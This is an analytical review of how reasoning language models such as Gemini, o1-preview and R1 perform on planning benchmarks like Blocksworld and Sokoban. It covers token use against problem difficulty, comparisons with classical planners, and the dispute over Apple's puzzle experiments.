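Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from two domains, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts), where it solved 89 of the 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. DecStar did better than Scorpion Maidu in both Childsnack and Spanner, so running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks.

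Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where plans repeat a simple pattern. The Sokoban results fit that explanation, because Sokoban has no such pattern and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of its tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The results for Miconic, an elevator domain, don't fit, because carrying the passengers one at a time always works, yet Gemini solved 36 of the 45 tasks and every planner solved them all. Some Miconic plans are over a thousand actions long, so Gemini may have used a sound method but made mistakes in applying it.

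On Blocksworld, both of the newest Gemini models beat all three planners. The researchers read Gemini's reasoning text and found that it often used the table-first procedure. By the earlier rough token estimates, a model that restates the whole arrangement after every action would reach Gemini's reasoning limit of 65,536 tokens at about 45 blocks. With 477 blocks it would need about seven million tokens, although the plan alone would take only about 19,000. So on the largest tasks, even a model that follows a fixed procedure has to keep track of the blocks without writing out the whole arrangement each time.

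With only 45 tasks and one attempt at each, differences of three or four tasks could easily be chance. Chance probably explains why Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 35 to 39 when the names became random strings.

Most results for newer models come from other tests, so they are hard to compare with these. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), however, used 600 Mystery problems from PlanBench and reports 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's score is far below what o1-preview scored in 2024. GPT-5.2 may have run with little or no reasoning, in which case its score reflects that setting more than the model's ability.

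*MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topological problems, which are about how things connect rather than how far apart they are. GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages on the full benchmark, 49.8% on the planning tasks and 59.5% on the reasoning tasks. At the easiest level, it scored 81.9% on planning, while people scored 99.9%. These planning problems were evidently still difficult for the strongest models in September 2026, although we can't tell from this result how they would do on Blocksworld.

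### Whether the gain comes from training or from tokens

GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in their training as well as in their use of reasoning tokens, so the tokens may not explain all of the jump from 35.5% to 97.8%. Kambhampati and colleagues separate the two influences, using R1 as their example. In training, the model generates several responses to a question, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A program scores the responses by checking the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make responses like the successful ones more likely. Many rounds of this change the probabilities of the tokens, but the model's architecture stays the same and it still generates one token at a time.

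Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as gradually compiling the checker's verdicts into the model. If they are right, training may have improved the plans R1 tends to write, and R1 would keep some of its advantage if it wrote fewer tokens. They also object to calling R1's longer outputs a new use of test-time compute, because the length of ordinary models' answers had always varied with the question.

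Non-reasoning models can also gain from writing more. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted one such model, GPT-4.1, to work step by step. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of 300 Blocksworld puzzles with an average of 556 tokens. The puzzles aren't PlanBench's, so the score isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's. Still, the result suggests that a good score on small, ordinary Blocksworld problems may require neither special training nor thousands of tokens. On a Mystery version, GPT-4.1 wrote seven times as much and solved only 18%.

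Corrêa and colleagues instructed the models to "provide only the plan". This gave GPT-4.1 little opportunity to write intermediate steps, while GPT-5 could still write a trace before its answer. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning likely caused the improvement. The extra room to write may also have contributed, and these two scores aren't enough to separate the effects.

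A better test keeps the model fixed and changes only the reasoning setting. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) did this with pictures of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15% of the mazes with reasoning off, 92% at low effort and 96% at medium effort. Since the model was the same each time, the difference must come from the setting. But a model that has learned to answer after a long trace may do unusually badly when it has to answer at once, so a model trained to answer directly might score higher than 15%.

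More reasoning did not help some other models in that study. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4% of the mazes whether reasoning was off or at low effort, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 6% to 2%. Perhaps those models could not read the pictures well enough for reasoning to help.

### Contamination and disguised domains

Part of a high score may come from training data. That data may have included the test problems themselves, which is a concern with PlanBench's public set, or it may have covered the domain and how to solve problems in it.

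When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the Mystery vocabulary with new random names, o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, and o1-mini and R1 lost a similar number of percentage points. The models still solved some of the problems, so familiarity with the old vocabulary can't explain all of their success. It may explain some of it, but the drop could also come from the new prompt format, which included full PDDL descriptions, or from random strings being harder to work with.

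In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates (the words for facts such as "clear") in their Blocksworld problems and changed nothing else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. Unfamiliar names can lower a score by themselves, so a drop after renaming isn't good evidence that a model had memorised the answers.

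Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, so memorised answers are much less of a worry. Prior knowledge of the domains could still help, even with random names. In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure: Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting a floor), Sokoban and Transport. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

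When the tasks were disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't, a loss of seven tasks in each group. If recognition had kept the scores up, the model should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. Recognition might still have mattered within a particular domain, because the domains differ in other ways and a loss of seven tasks is small. But the model could clearly solve many disguised tasks without naming the domain. R1 did far worse under disguise, and its Blocksworld score fell from 19 to 3.

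Restating a problem in a different form may make it harder for a model to recognize than changing the names does. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* gave Gemini 3 Pro problems equivalent to Blocksworld but stated as changes to a graph, a network of points and links. The model scored lower on these than on Blocksworld, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar framing. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the same model scored no lower on Blocksworld when only the names changed. But Gemini 3 Pro sometimes solved graph problems that were harder than Blocksworld problems it failed, which would be odd if it could only repeat a textbook method.

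Recognising a disguised domain is a useful ability, and a human expert would do the same, but it makes token counts harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and it used some of that extra computation to work out what the problem was rather than to search for a plan.

### Whether the comparison with planners is fair

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that anyone assessing a reasoning model should compare it with alternatives. On their problems, the planner Fast Downward is faster, practically free and always right, whereas a language model's plan needs checking. Corrêa and colleagues also find that planners use fewer resources. Their planners often finish within seconds on one processor core, while R1 alone requires more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Even where language models solve as many tasks, they take orders of magnitude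 more time and energy.

A common reply is that someone has to write the formal problem description that a planner needs. *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025) makes this point about Fast Downward. A language model can start from ordinary text, which is an advantage in practice, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test this because they gave every solver the same PDDL. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a cheap language model could translate the text into PDDL for a planner to solve. If the translation contained errors, the planner would produce a correct plan for the wrong problem.

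The time limits also affect the result. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave versions of LAMA and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 180 seconds per Blocksworld problem, but did not equalise the hardware. A comparison at equal cost would give the planners much longer, since the 42 cents that o1-preview cost for an average problem would pay for hours on a single processor core. It is uncertain how much this would change the scores, because search time can grow so quickly with problem size that hours more would let a planner solve only slightly larger problems.

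The solvers also start with different knowledge of Blocksworld. Scorpion Maidu is a general-purpose planner and has no stored method for these tasks, such as putting every block on the table. With 477 blocks, it has to search among about 455,000 possible stacking, unstacking, picking-up and putting-down actions. Gemini often uses the table method. A short program written for Blocksworld could solve all 45 tasks almost instantly, so Gemini's score of 34 against 29 is weak evidence that it searches better than a planner. But Gemini covers all eight domains without anyone programming a method for each, which is also what a general planner is meant to do. The test therefore seems a reasonable comparison of general tools for finding a valid plan. It doesn't cover finding the shortest plan, where Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive lead.

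*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) favours using language models to write planners instead of plans. A planner can then solve many problems with little or no further use of the model, so the user pays for most of the tokens only once, when the planner is written.

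## How token use changes with problem difficulty

A high score doesn't show what a model used its tokens for, so researchers have counted the reasoning tokens models use on problems of known difficulty and looked for a pattern. Token use that rises with the number of nodes a search algorithm expands would suggest that the model is searching, while token use that rises with plan length would suggest that it is following a procedure.

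### o1-preview on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues published three plots of o1-preview's reasoning token use against problem difficulty in September 2024. On Mystery Blocksworld, the average number of reasoning tokens rose with the optimal plan length. In a second plot, token use levels off as plans get longer. Its caption doesn't name the problem set, so the difference could be due to the wording, the size of the problems or something else. In the third plot, which covers ordinary Blocksworld, token use did not track the number of node expansions a problem requires.

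The rise on Mystery Blocksworld is consistent with either search or a procedure, because with three to five blocks, longer plans also take more expansions to find. The plot of node expansions is more informative, and is evidence against something like breadth-first search. But the number of expansions depends on the algorithm, which the caption doesn't identify, and a well-guided search expands few states beyond those along the plan. The results also come from different versions of the domain, and o1-preview may have used a familiar method on ordinary Blocksworld and a slower one on the disguised version. In their October follow-up, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the plot of node expansions and dropped the other two plots.

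They also suggested that the billed tokens might cover only the line of reasoning that o1 finally selected. If so, the count would exclude any earlier search.

Their main suspicion, though, was that OpenAI had capped the reasoning tokens per problem. They pointed to the levelling off and to the scatter of individual problems in the node-expansion plot. The follow-up states that OpenAI was capping o1's reasoning internally and gave users no control over it. A cap would explain both results, since token use can't keep rising with plan length or node expansions once runs reach it.

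The prices in the follow-up make a simple token cap a less convincing explanation. The 110 longer Blocksworld problems cost $52.12, or 47 cents per problem, while 55 Sokoban levels cost $42.89, or 78 cents per level. Longer prompts may account for part of the difference, but reasoning tokens probably made up most of the cost. So o1-preview seems to have generated many more tokens on a typical Sokoban level than on a typical long Blocksworld problem. A cap may have cut off the longest Blocksworld runs, but the average run apparently stopped well short of what the model could generate.

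### Gemini 3 Pro on larger problems

The most detailed measurements come from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, which Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2026. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the Blocksworld rules in PDDL, one solved example and a problem, and checked its plan with VAL. Google's interface reports the number of reasoning tokens for each run.

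The problems form four series, each getting harder in a different way. The goal in every problem involves a few target blocks buried in towers.

| Series | What grows | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, from about 10 blocks to about 1,000; one target | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, from 4 to 207; one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
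| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, from 2 to 100; two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | Towers, heights and targets together | 16 of 33 | 16 |

The placement of the targets makes the optimal plan length easy to calculate. If *T* is the set of targets and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the shortest plan has

*C* = Σ 2·depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum runs over all targets. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions. The targets then form a single tower. The bottom one stays where it is, and each of the others takes two more actions. Interleaved Harvest needs a slightly different formula. (The optimal lengths listed for High Towers are all odd, which this formula can't produce. A final action to lift the target would explain it, but the paper doesn't mention one.)

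The smallest Grand Challenge problem is the one mentioned earlier, in which b3 has to go onto b16. It has 50 blocks in six towers. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so

*C* = 2·7 + 2·3 + 2·(2 − 1) = 22.

Gemini found a plan of this length. Across all the series, its successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the shortest plan. At that rate, the b3 problem would take roughly 1,030 tokens.

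That is far too few tokens to write out a breadth-first search. At the start, each of the six top blocks can go onto one of the five other towers or onto the table, which makes 36 possible moves. Uncovering both targets alone takes ten moves. With about 36 options each time, there are more than 10¹⁵ sequences of ten moves, although many lead to the same arrangement.

Gemini didn't strictly follow the table-first procedure either. That procedure would put 44 blocks on the table and take 90 actions, whereas Gemini cleared only the blocks above the two targets. By the earlier estimate that writing an action takes ten tokens, 47 tokens per action are enough to write each action four or five times, but not to restate the positions of 50 blocks after each one, which would take about 400 tokens every time.

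### How often the plans were optimal

Gemini solved 61 of the 174 problems in the four series, 43 of them optimally. The abstract's claim that language models track the optimal plan length "with near-perfect precision" is true of High Towers and the Grand Challenge if one counts only the problems Gemini solved.

The claims about Harvest are harder to defend. The main text describes the model's successful plans as strictly optimal, but in the detailed results, 5 of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, including one with 456 actions where 268 would have been enough. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest and Interleaved Harvest, but the rates calculated from the detailed results are 33% and 36%, respectively.

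The abstract's other strong claim, that these models significantly outperform LAMA, depends on a short time limit. LAMA solved 24 of the 174 problems with only 60 seconds for each, whereas Corrêa and colleagues gave it 30 minutes per problem in their tests.

In Interleaved Harvest, the most revealing series, each tower holds two targets, and the goal tower takes blocks from different towers in turn, so a solver can no longer finish one tower before starting the next. It can save two actions per tower by moving the upper target straight to the goal tower instead of putting it on the table first. Gemini found the shortest plan for only 5 of the 50 problems. Its other 13 valid plans were mostly 25% to 35% too long, or about three extra actions per tower. Unnecessary stops on the table would account for two of those three.

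Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini falls back on a less efficient clearing method when the towers interact. That seems right, and the method looks more like a fixed routine than the result of comparing alternatives. However, the evidence is weaker than it might seem, because the prompt asked for a correct plan rather than the shortest one.

### Why a constant rate suggests a procedure

The model uses 47 tokens per action whether the plan has 22 actions or several hundred, as one would expect if it were carrying out a procedure. Unguided search would use more tokens per action as plans got longer. Bohnet and colleagues also favour the explanation that the model simulates the plan step by step, although they describe this process as a search algorithm that the model runs in its own text.

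Finding the blocks above b3 hardly counts as search. A solver looks for the block on b3, then for the block on that one, and so on to the top of the tower. Each fact leads to exactly one next block, so there are no alternatives to compare or abandon.

The design of the problems also limits what can be learned from them. In every series except Interleaved Harvest, the targets sit in separate towers, so a solver can clear the towers one by one in any order. None of these problems contains the shared deadlocks that make finding the shortest plan hard in general, so even a model capable of search would have little use for it.

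Token use can also grow steadily when a problem requires no search. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction. They varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 cells and ran each length eight times in each of four orientations.

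On correct answers, each extra corridor cell added about 30 reasoning and answer tokens for GPT-5-mini, 39 for the open model GPT-oss 120B and 51 for DeepSeek R1. These rates are similar to Gemini's 47 per action, although token counts from different models are only roughly comparable. Corridor length explained only 35% to 62% of the variation in tokens, depending on the model. The models did badly once a plan needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues think this was mainly because the models miscounted the cells, which has little to do with search.

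### The effect of disguising the names

Gemini 3.1 Pro generated many more reasoning tokens when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues found that it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Renaming doesn't make the underlying problem harder, so something else must explain the increase.

Some of the extra tokens come from longer names. If a random string takes ten tokens to write, an action with two objects takes about thirty, compared with ten in ordinary Blocksworld.

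But longer names can't be the whole explanation in every case. The ordinary words in Mystery Blocksworld take about as many tokens as the words they replace, yet o1-preview took about twice as long on those problems as on the originals. If time is a fair guide to tokens here, it wrote about twice as much for reasons other than the length of the names. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested 200 problems from Logistics, the package-delivery domain. Randomizing the names raised the average time from 84 seconds to 167 and lowered the share of correct plans from 94% to 52%.

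The extra tokens could come from working out what the disguised actions do, from checking more often, or from trying alternatives because the model has no familiar method to apply. Only trying alternatives is search for a plan. Because the wording affects token use, a rate such as 47 tokens per action applies to a particular model and wording rather than to Blocksworld in general.

### Runs that stop at the cap

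A token cap can change how token use appears to vary with difficulty. Suppose four increasingly hard problems would take a model 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the cap is 10,000. The recorded numbers would be 4,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 10,000. A plot of them would level off at the cap, even though the number of tokens needed doubles with each problem.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) sets out a way to deal with this. If *T* is the length a run would have reached naturally and *C* is the cap (not the plan length, as in the earlier formula), the recorded length is min(*T*, *C*). Statisticians call a run that reaches the cap right-censored because they know only that *T* is at least *C*, just as they know only a minimum survival time for a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Such runs should stay in the data, marked as unfinished. Leaving them out understates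 the model's token use, and treating the cap as their natural length does the same to a lesser degree. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's disguised tasks, for instance, the real increase in token use may be larger than the recorded one.

The cap distorted the results differently in the corridor tests. Monti and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, and the models often reached that limit in longer corridors. The researchers read the traces and found that the usual cause was a model repeating the same action or piece of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. With twice the cap, many of those runs might have continued repeating for twice as long, so the average token count for failed runs depends heavily on the cap the researchers chose.

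Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro fails when a problem needs more reasoning than the model can generate. Failed runs did tend to use many tokens, but most Grand Challenge failures begin at plans of about 500 actions, which would take only about 24,000 tokens at the usual rate. If Gemini 3 Pro has the same 65,536-token limit as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it could generate enough tokens for almost 1,400 actions at that rate.

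The evidence from failed plans is more mixed. Gemini failed 17 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems. For eight of these, the results list no plan length, which may mean that the model never produced a plan. For five others, it returned invalid plans with exactly the optimal number of actions, 1,284 in one case. A model that ran out of tokens halfway through would be unlikely to produce a plan of the right length, so a mistake in one or more actions is a better explanation. Gemini also solved the 1,284-action problem when the researchers restated it as changes to a graph, so plan length alone doesn't explain that failure.

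### Averages over solved problems

The figure of 47 tokens per action covers only successful runs, which were about a third of the total. Failed runs generally used more. If Gemini reaches a valid plan mainly when everything goes smoothly, then averaging only over valid plans favors short, regular traces and excludes any runs in which it tried several approaches and got lost. The constant rate is good evidence of how Gemini solves these problems when it succeeds, but not of what it does in general.

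In the corridor tests, each extra cell added between 55 and 86 tokens on wrong answers, compared with 30 to 51 on correct ones. Token use also varied much more on wrong answers.

Measuring only solved problems can also hide a change in whether token use rises or falls with difficulty. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses Tents, a logic puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and every row and column has the right number. A known program can solve these puzzles in time proportional to grid size. On solved puzzles, token use grew roughly linearly with grid size for both DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

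None of the models solved a grid with more than 100 cells, however, so the line stops there. When Estermann and Wattenhofer included o3-mini's failures, its token use peaked at about 100 cells and then fell. They didn't see this in the other models, but Shojaee and colleagues report a similar fall on other puzzles. Extending the line fitted to the successes would therefore give wrong predictions of token use on larger grids. The slope also became steeper when Estermann and Wattenhofer raised o3-mini's effort setting, and the model used more tokens even on small puzzles it could already solve at a lower setting.

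Including every run creates a different problem, because the share of runs that succeed changes with difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four difficulty levels.

| Level | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 accuracy | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
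| Easy for humans | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Normal for humans | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Hard for humans | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

The average token count comes mostly from successful attempts at the trivial level and almost entirely from failed ones at the hardest. The rising averages therefore show that both models used more tokens on harder puzzles, but not how many tokens it takes to solve a hard one.

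In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, a 2026 study of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average over all attempts fell 13%, from 62,800 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest. Over failed attempts alone, the average fell 31%, from 79,100 to 54,800. Successful attempts used fewer tokens and were common only at the easiest level, so including them lowered that level's average and hid most of the decline.

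*ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, measures tokens per solved task by dividing the tokens from all runs, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. In one of its two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at low reasoning effort (13,274), compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. But this measure combines the length of a run with the chance of success, so it is less suitable for studying how a model's behavior changes as problems get harder.

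### Plan length and search effort

A long plan can be easy to find. For problems about finding a path through a network, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) distinguishes the distance to the goal from the "lookahead", the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the next correct step. If the starting point has only one exit, the next step is obvious, however far away the goal is.

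The Sokoban corridor is an extreme case because its plan is long but requires almost no lookahead. The problems in High Towers, Harvest and the Grand Challenge are similar once the solver has worked out which blocks cover the targets, because removing any of those blocks that has nothing on top of it is always a correct next step. Plotting tokens against plan length for such problems measures how much a model writes per action, but gives little evidence of how it would handle choices that require lookahead.

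Comparing series gives somewhat better evidence, because problems from different series can have similar plan lengths but differ greatly in other ways. Gemini solved a Harvest problem with 69 towers, about 450 blocks and an optimal plan of 542 actions, and a High Towers problem with 12 towers, about 3,500 blocks and an optimal plan of 557 actions. The Harvest problem has 4,761 possible first moves, because each of the 69 top blocks can go onto any of the 68 other towers or onto the table, while the High Towers problem has 144.

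An unguided search would need vastly different amounts of computation for the two, and a model that kept restating the whole arrangement would write about eight times as much for the second. Yet Bohnet and colleagues report that all their series follow the same trend of about 47 tokens per action. So on the problems Gemini solved, its token use seems to have depended on the number of actions needed, and hardly at all on the number of alternatives or irrelevant blocks.

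## The Apple puzzle experiments and the dispute over them

In June 2025, ten months before Bohnet and colleagues published their measurements of Gemini, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that the reasoning models they tested solved no puzzles past a certain size. The models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens on these puzzles than on easier ones, although they were well below their token cap. The Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, treats this as a limit on how far reasoning can scale. Rebuttals appeared within days, and Apple published a revised version in November.

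Most of the argument concerned Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Blocks World, the paper's version of Blocksworld, got far less attention.

### The puzzles and the models

Each of the four puzzles has a size *N* that the researchers can raise one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | *N* counts | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^*N* − 1 |
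| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to *N* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Blocks | Roughly proportional to *N* |

The main comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and between DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Apple chose these models because their reasoning text is readable, unlike that of OpenAI's models. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a cap of 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the proposed moves one by one, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

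### Blocks World with three stacks

In the Blocks World problems described in the appendix, *N* blocks start in two equal stacks in alphabetical order, and a third position is empty. The goal is a single stack in the first position that alternates between blocks from the two original stacks. With four blocks, A starts under B in the first position and C starts under D in the second. The goal, from bottom to top, is D, B, C, A.

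The puzzle has no table space beyond its three positions, which makes it quite different from PlanBench's. On an open table, the solver could finish in four moves by putting D on the table and then stacking B, C and A on it in that order. With three positions it takes seven. The new stack has to stand where A and B are, so both must leave first, and piling them in the third position would bury B under A. The solver can instead put B on D, A in the third position and B back on A, and then build the goal stack by moving D, B, C and A.

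The same method works for any even number of blocks. It takes *N* − 1 moves to clear the first position and *N* to build the stack, or 2*N* − 1 in all. The table-first procedure doesn't work here, because four or more blocks can't stand separately in three positions.

The table below uses the earlier rough estimates that a move takes 10 tokens and a description of an arrangement takes eight tokens per block. The number of arrangements is *N*! times the (*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)/2 ways of splitting a line of blocks into three stacks, some possibly empty.

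| Blocks | Arrangements | Moves by this method | Tokens for the answer | Tokens if the model restates every arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 7 | 70 | 300 |
| 10 | 240 million | 19 | 190 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 39 | 390 | 6,600 |
| 30 | 10³⁵ | 59 | 590 | 15,000 |
| 40 | 7 × 10⁵⁰ | 79 | 790 | 26,000 |

A 40-block answer therefore uses about 1% of the cap, and a model could describe all 40 blocks after every move and still use less than half of the cap.

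Both thinking and non-thinking models still failed completely on large problems, which meant more than 40 blocks in the June version and 30 or more in the revised version. R1's accuracy was only 44.1% at four blocks, which is surprising because it solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. The most likely reason is the three-position limit, since a method that relies on unlimited table space either breaks the rules here or buries a block that the solver needs next.

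The setup is also narrow. The start and goal follow a fixed pattern, so there seems to be only one problem at each size, and all 25 attempts are at that problem. If it is unusually hard, it can lower the score for that size because there are no other problems to offset it.

### Equal token budgets

A reasoning model usually generates far more tokens than an ordinary one, so comparing one answer from each favours the reasoning model. Shojaee and colleagues therefore also compared each pair of models at equal numbers of tokens, using pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

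Suppose a reasoning trace takes 20,000 tokens and a plain answer takes 1,000. The plain model can then make 20 attempts with the same number of tokens as one trace. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If each attempt has no chance of success, making more attempts doesn't help.

On easy puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better. The thinking models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed on hard ones however many tokens they had. By contrast, on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the non-thinking models roughly matched the thinking models once they had the same number of tokens.

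Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, even if the model can't tell which one. This is reasonable for planning because a verifier can pick out the valid plan with very little computation. The results in the medium range are therefore good evidence that long traces can do something that repeated short attempts can't. But the published curves average over all four puzzles, which become difficult at very different sizes, so they don't show how wide the medium range is for Blocks World or whether thinking gives the same advantage there.

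### Tokens that rise and then fall

For the token counts, Apple added OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model from the Qwen family trained on R1's outputs. All five models produced more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then began to produce fewer near the size where accuracy collapsed. This drop in tokens was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude.

A search program that hasn't found a plan keeps searching until it runs out of states, time or memory. If these models had been searching like this, they would have hit the token cap on the largest puzzles. Their token use fell instead, which is fairly strong evidence against exhaustive search, even in a model whose token use rose with difficulty on smaller puzzles.

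The averages include every attempt, so the falling part of the curve comes almost entirely from failed runs, as it did for o3-mini on the Tents puzzle.

### Candidate plans inside the traces

Shojaee and colleagues prompted the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. This let the researchers extract the candidate plans from Claude's traces, run each through the simulator, and record how far into the trace it appeared.

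On easy puzzles, Claude tended to write correct plans early and then went on to write incorrect ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it wrote incorrect plans first and correct ones mostly later. On the hardest puzzles, it wrote no correct plans, and it often settled on an early wrong answer and used its remaining tokens without correcting it.

The pattern on moderately hard puzzles looks like search over whole plans, in which the model proposes one, rejects it and tries another. But the method doesn't count partial plans that Claude abandoned or plans that it repeated, which would be the most useful things to count. It records only complete lists of moves and keeps only the first copy of identical plans.

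Hanoi with two disks takes three moves. In at least one published trace for this puzzle, Claude finds the solution at once and then goes over it six more times. Part of what the paper calls "overthinking" was a reaction to Apple's faulty prompt. The goal description was garbled and missing a disk, and Claude goes back to this defect twice. It also rechecks the answer because it recalls a request for the minimum sequence of moves.

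A River Crossing trace shows something closer to search. With two pairs, Claude tries four opening moves and rejects them all, three of them for rule violations that don't exist. It then returns to one of the rejected openings, overlooks a real violation at the third move, and presents the plan as correct. Claude does propose, check and drop alternatives, but it checks them so poorly that the search is worth little.

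### The output-length objection

The best-known rebuttal is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* because of its errors. The rebuttal's arguments are still worth testing, because other people made most of them too and the corrected version fixes some of the mistakes.

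One argument is that Tower of Hanoi solutions become too long to write. Lawsen calculates that a 64,000-token cap allows 12 or 13 disks at 10 tokens per move, though the correct figure is 12, since 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. With more disks, a model is certain to fail however well it reasons. But most models failed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short before the limit forces them to. In a replication he cites, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

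He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. The test shows that the models know the method, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they can carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. Every answer was short, but the model still failed consistently at about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation even for Hanoi.

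In Blocks World it explains almost nothing, because a 30-block answer takes about 600 tokens. A more promising explanation is that small errors add up. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, R1's 44.1% accuracy on four-block puzzles, which take seven moves, would imply an error rate of about 11% per move. Accuracy would then be about 11% at ten blocks and 1% at 20. With 25 attempts per size, a model with 1% accuracy would usually get none right. On a chart with few sizes, this steady decline would look like a sudden collapse. The real error rate probably isn't constant, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a fall to zero accuracy doesn't by itself imply a threshold in the model's reasoning.

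*BeyondBench* (September 2025), a set of algorithmic problems, suggests that accuracy can fall either gradually or suddenly as problems grow. It reports a roughly linear decline on arithmetic and sorting, but a sudden drop on Sudoku and on placing chess queens so that none attacks another.

### Unsolvable River Crossing problems

Some of Apple's River Crossing problems had no solution. With a boat that holds *k* people, the puzzle is solvable only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Apple kept the boat's capacity at three as the number of pairs grew, so all problems with six or more pairs were impossible, and the models scored zero for failing to solve them.

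This was a mistake, and it invalidates the results at those sizes, but it doesn't explain the failures at smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a solvable problem that takes 11 moves, and usually went wrong by about the fourth move. Lawsen also suggests that the models lost points for correctly recognising impossible problems, but he gives no evidence for this. On PlanBench, o1-preview had usually failed to recognise such problems.

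When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a four-place boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-place boat, where it also used the most tokens. A four-place boat leaves so much freedom that a simple pattern of crossings works for any number of pairs, whereas five pairs in a three-place boat have very few workable plans.

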